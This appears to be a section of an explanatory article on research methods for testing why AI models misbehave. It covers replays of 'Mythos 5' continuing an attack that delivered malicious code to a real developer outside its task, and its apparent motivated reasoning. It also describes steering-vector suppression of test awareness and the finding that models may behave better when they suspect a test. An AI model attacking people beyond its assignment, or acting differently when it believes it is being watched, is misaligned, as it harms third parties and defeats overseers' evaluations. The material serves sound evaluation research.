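To test this explanation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode with edited evidence. A model can process only a limited amount of text, so in long tasks it continues from a summary of its earlier work. The institute's researchers edited that summary:

1. They summarized the run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code.
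2. They replaced misleading words, such as "personas", with neutral ones, such as "people".
3. They made up to 16 further edits. One said that the model was on the live public internet, another that the developer was not an authorized target, and another that the attack would affect real people.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access produced realistic responses to its commands.
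5. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from 0 to 16 edits in steps of two. Any harmful action against the developer counted as continuing the attack, and so did attempting or preparing one.

A model's text is partly random, so each level gives a rate instead of a single answer to what would have happened.

With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 replays. A true rate of 89% would produce that result about one time in twenty, so the experiment may have missed a small effect. The setup does not force an attack, since the ten models the researchers analyzed this way continued in only 42% of replays overall.

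The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 replays. The earlier edits had already said that the developer was real and out of scope. The new section added a direct prohibition, an order to undo earlier actions and a prominent heading. The experiment does not separate the effects of these three additions, but together they stopped most of the attacks that had continued when the edits only stated the facts.

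### Changing the evidence may not change the belief

The replay changed the evidence about the developer but may not have changed the model's belief. When Järviniemi and colleagues stopped the task and asked Mythos 5 directly, about four edits were enough for it to say, more often than not, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked when the task resumed.

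Asking the model directly changes the prompt, so its answer may not match whatever guides it during the task. Answers also depended on the wording of the question. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When asked only whether the developer was real, just three of them showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

In the 25 replays with all 16 edits, the researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer it attacked, the more often it said that the developer was simulated, although the results of its commands were mostly evidence against this. Another model, Claude Opus 5, judged whether those results linked the developer to the exercise. It found evidence against a link in 18 replays, no net evidence in 6 and evidence for a link in 1.

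Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion lets it continue its task. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from the model's own reasoning and answers, which they cannot verify.

The constant attack rate could have at least two other explanations. The belief may make no difference to the attack, or the drive to finish the task may be enough to cause it without the belief, as when either of two components can produce an output alone. Changing the evidence cannot distinguish these from motivated reasoning, because nobody knows whether the belief changed during the task. To find out, researchers could record activations when the model answers that the developer is real, patch them into the resumed task, and see whether the attack stops.

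The edited summary also has a weakness. It still listed the malicious code among the next steps, but a model that had learned the facts earlier might never have made that plan. The resulting prompt resembles a patched run because it combines new facts with an old plan, and such prompts would be rare in ordinary use.

The replay therefore shows whether this information would have stopped the attack at a late stage. XenoSpectrum reports that recognizing the harm early reduced attacks, but that the model almost never stopped once it had begun an attack. To learn what Mythos 5 would have done if it had known the facts from the start, an investigator should replay the run from a point before the model chose the repository.

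### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack someone outside its assigned task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. The rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the decline. The institute cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognized a test. The possibility of an alignment test (a test of the model's conduct) appeared in Mythos 5's written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the reasoning of the newer Anthropic models.

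A researcher can't establish whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its conduct by comparing runs in which it mentions a test with runs in which it does not. Scenarios that look artificial may differ in other ways that affect conduct. Rewriting the scenarios to look real is better, but the researcher has to find every clue that the model might use, which is a reason to intervene on the suspicion itself.

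### Suppress the representation of being tested

Anthropic has developed a way to do this with steering vectors. The news site gentic.news describes the method in an account of the UK institute's replication:

1. Choose two contrasting sentences, such as "This is a safety evaluation" and "This is a real deployment".
2. Run the model on each and record its activations in many layers.
3. Compute a steering vector v from the contrast, typically by subtracting the second set of activations from the first.

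To suppress the representation during a test scenario, the researcher subtracts αv from the model's activation a, where α sets the strength. The researcher then compares the rate of misconduct with and without the subtraction.

Anthropic has applied this approach to its own models in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes such an experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Reading the model's activations had already suggested that its written reasoning is an incomplete guide to what it is considering. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings on the same model, reports that about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests showed internal signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists among its limitations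 the chance that such awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

### Belief or disturbance

If misconduct rises under suppression, the model may be acting as it would in a situation it took to be real, or it may be reacting to something else the vector changed.

Only one of the two example sentences mentions safety, so subtracting v may also weaken the model's attention to safety. Misconduct could then rise even if the model still represented the situation as a test. Using many sentence pairs with varied wording, including some that never mention safety, would reduce this problem.

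A vector for "test" may also combine two suspicions with opposite effects. A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better, while one that thinks its targets are simulated may be more likely to attack them. In the institute's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. If one suspicion lowers the rate of misconduct by 20 percentage points and the other raises it by 20, removing both leaves the rate unchanged even though each affects it. Preliminary results reported by gentic.news suggest that vectors aimed at the model's belief about the purpose of a test may work at least as well as those that suppress awareness of testing altogether.

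The strength of the intervention also matters. Suppose activations along v average 4 on prompts that describe a test and 0 on prompts that describe real use, and the current value is 3. Subtracting 3 gives a value typical of real use. Subtracting 8 gives −5, which is further from the real-use average than the original 3. A change in conduct after subtracting 8 is therefore poor evidence of how the model behaves when it represents a situation as real.

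Even when suspicion is suppressed at the right strength, the clues that aroused it are still in the prompt. Clues and suspicion normally occur together, like h1 and h2 in the earlier examples, and suppression separates them. Later layers may also infer again from the clues that the model is being tested. If conduct does not change, the researcher should check whether the suspicion signal has returned in later layers before concluding that suspicion has no effect.

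Researchers can use random vectors of the same length to test whether any disturbance would raise misconduct. If a researcher tries 20 random vectors and the suppression vector is no different from them, it has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of having the largest effect. But if the researcher tries nine such suppression vectors and reports only the best, the chance that one of them ranks first is 9 in 29, or about 31%. A report should therefore give the results for every vector.

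As in the patching experiments, random vectors are a weak control, and vectors from unrelated contrasts, such as formal versus informal writing, are a stronger one. Adding v instead of subtracting it is another check, because we would not expect general disturbance to reduce misconduct.

The best evidence about belief would come from comparing suppression with a replay in which the researcher removes the clues from the prompt and leaves the activations alone. If misconduct rises about as much in the replay as under suppression, and unrelated vectors have little effect, then suspicion of a test was probably restraining the model. Suppression alone supports only the narrower conclusion that conduct in these scenarios depends on activations along v.

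### What to report

Readers can judge a causal claim about misconduct only if the report states:

- The question. The researcher may be asking what a direction does, or what the model would have done in a situation it took to be real. A claim about the actual cause of a single run must also say what the researcher held fixed and which states count as normal.
- The replacement value. For suppression, this means the sentences behind the vector, the layers, the token positions and the strength. For a replay, it means the full edited text and the point at which the run resumed.
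- The reference distribution. If the claim is about real use, the natural states should come from transcripts of real use as well as from tests.
- The distance from natural states, both where the researcher intervened and in later layers, next to the range for natural states that the researcher did not use to set up the measure.
- A second method that could go wrong in a different way, such as a replay to check a suppression experiment, and the result that the researcher expected from it.
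- The controls, including every vector tried and the spread of their effects. The report should also say whether the model could still do its ordinary work, since a model that has become incoherent may break rules by accident.
- The exact wording of the claim, with the model, the scenarios, the definition of misconduct and the number of runs.

As an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves in 4 of 200 test runs. When researchers subtract a test-awareness vector, it misbehaves in 20 of 200. With 20 random vectors of the same length, the rate is between 1% and 6%. The researchers have not run a replay. They write:

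> The model behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. In real use, it would misbehave five times as often.

The word "only" is wrong because the model still behaved well in 90% of runs under suppression. "Knows" treats a direction in the activations as a belief, and the second sentence applies a rate from altered test runs to unaltered real ones. The evidence supports this version:

> In these 200 test runs, subtracting the test-awareness vector raised the misconduct rate from 2% to 10%. Subtracting each of 20 random vectors of the same length never raised it above 6%. The model's conduct in these scenarios therefore depends on activations along the test-awareness vector. We have not tested whether removing the signs of a test from the prompt has the same effect, and we do not estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use.
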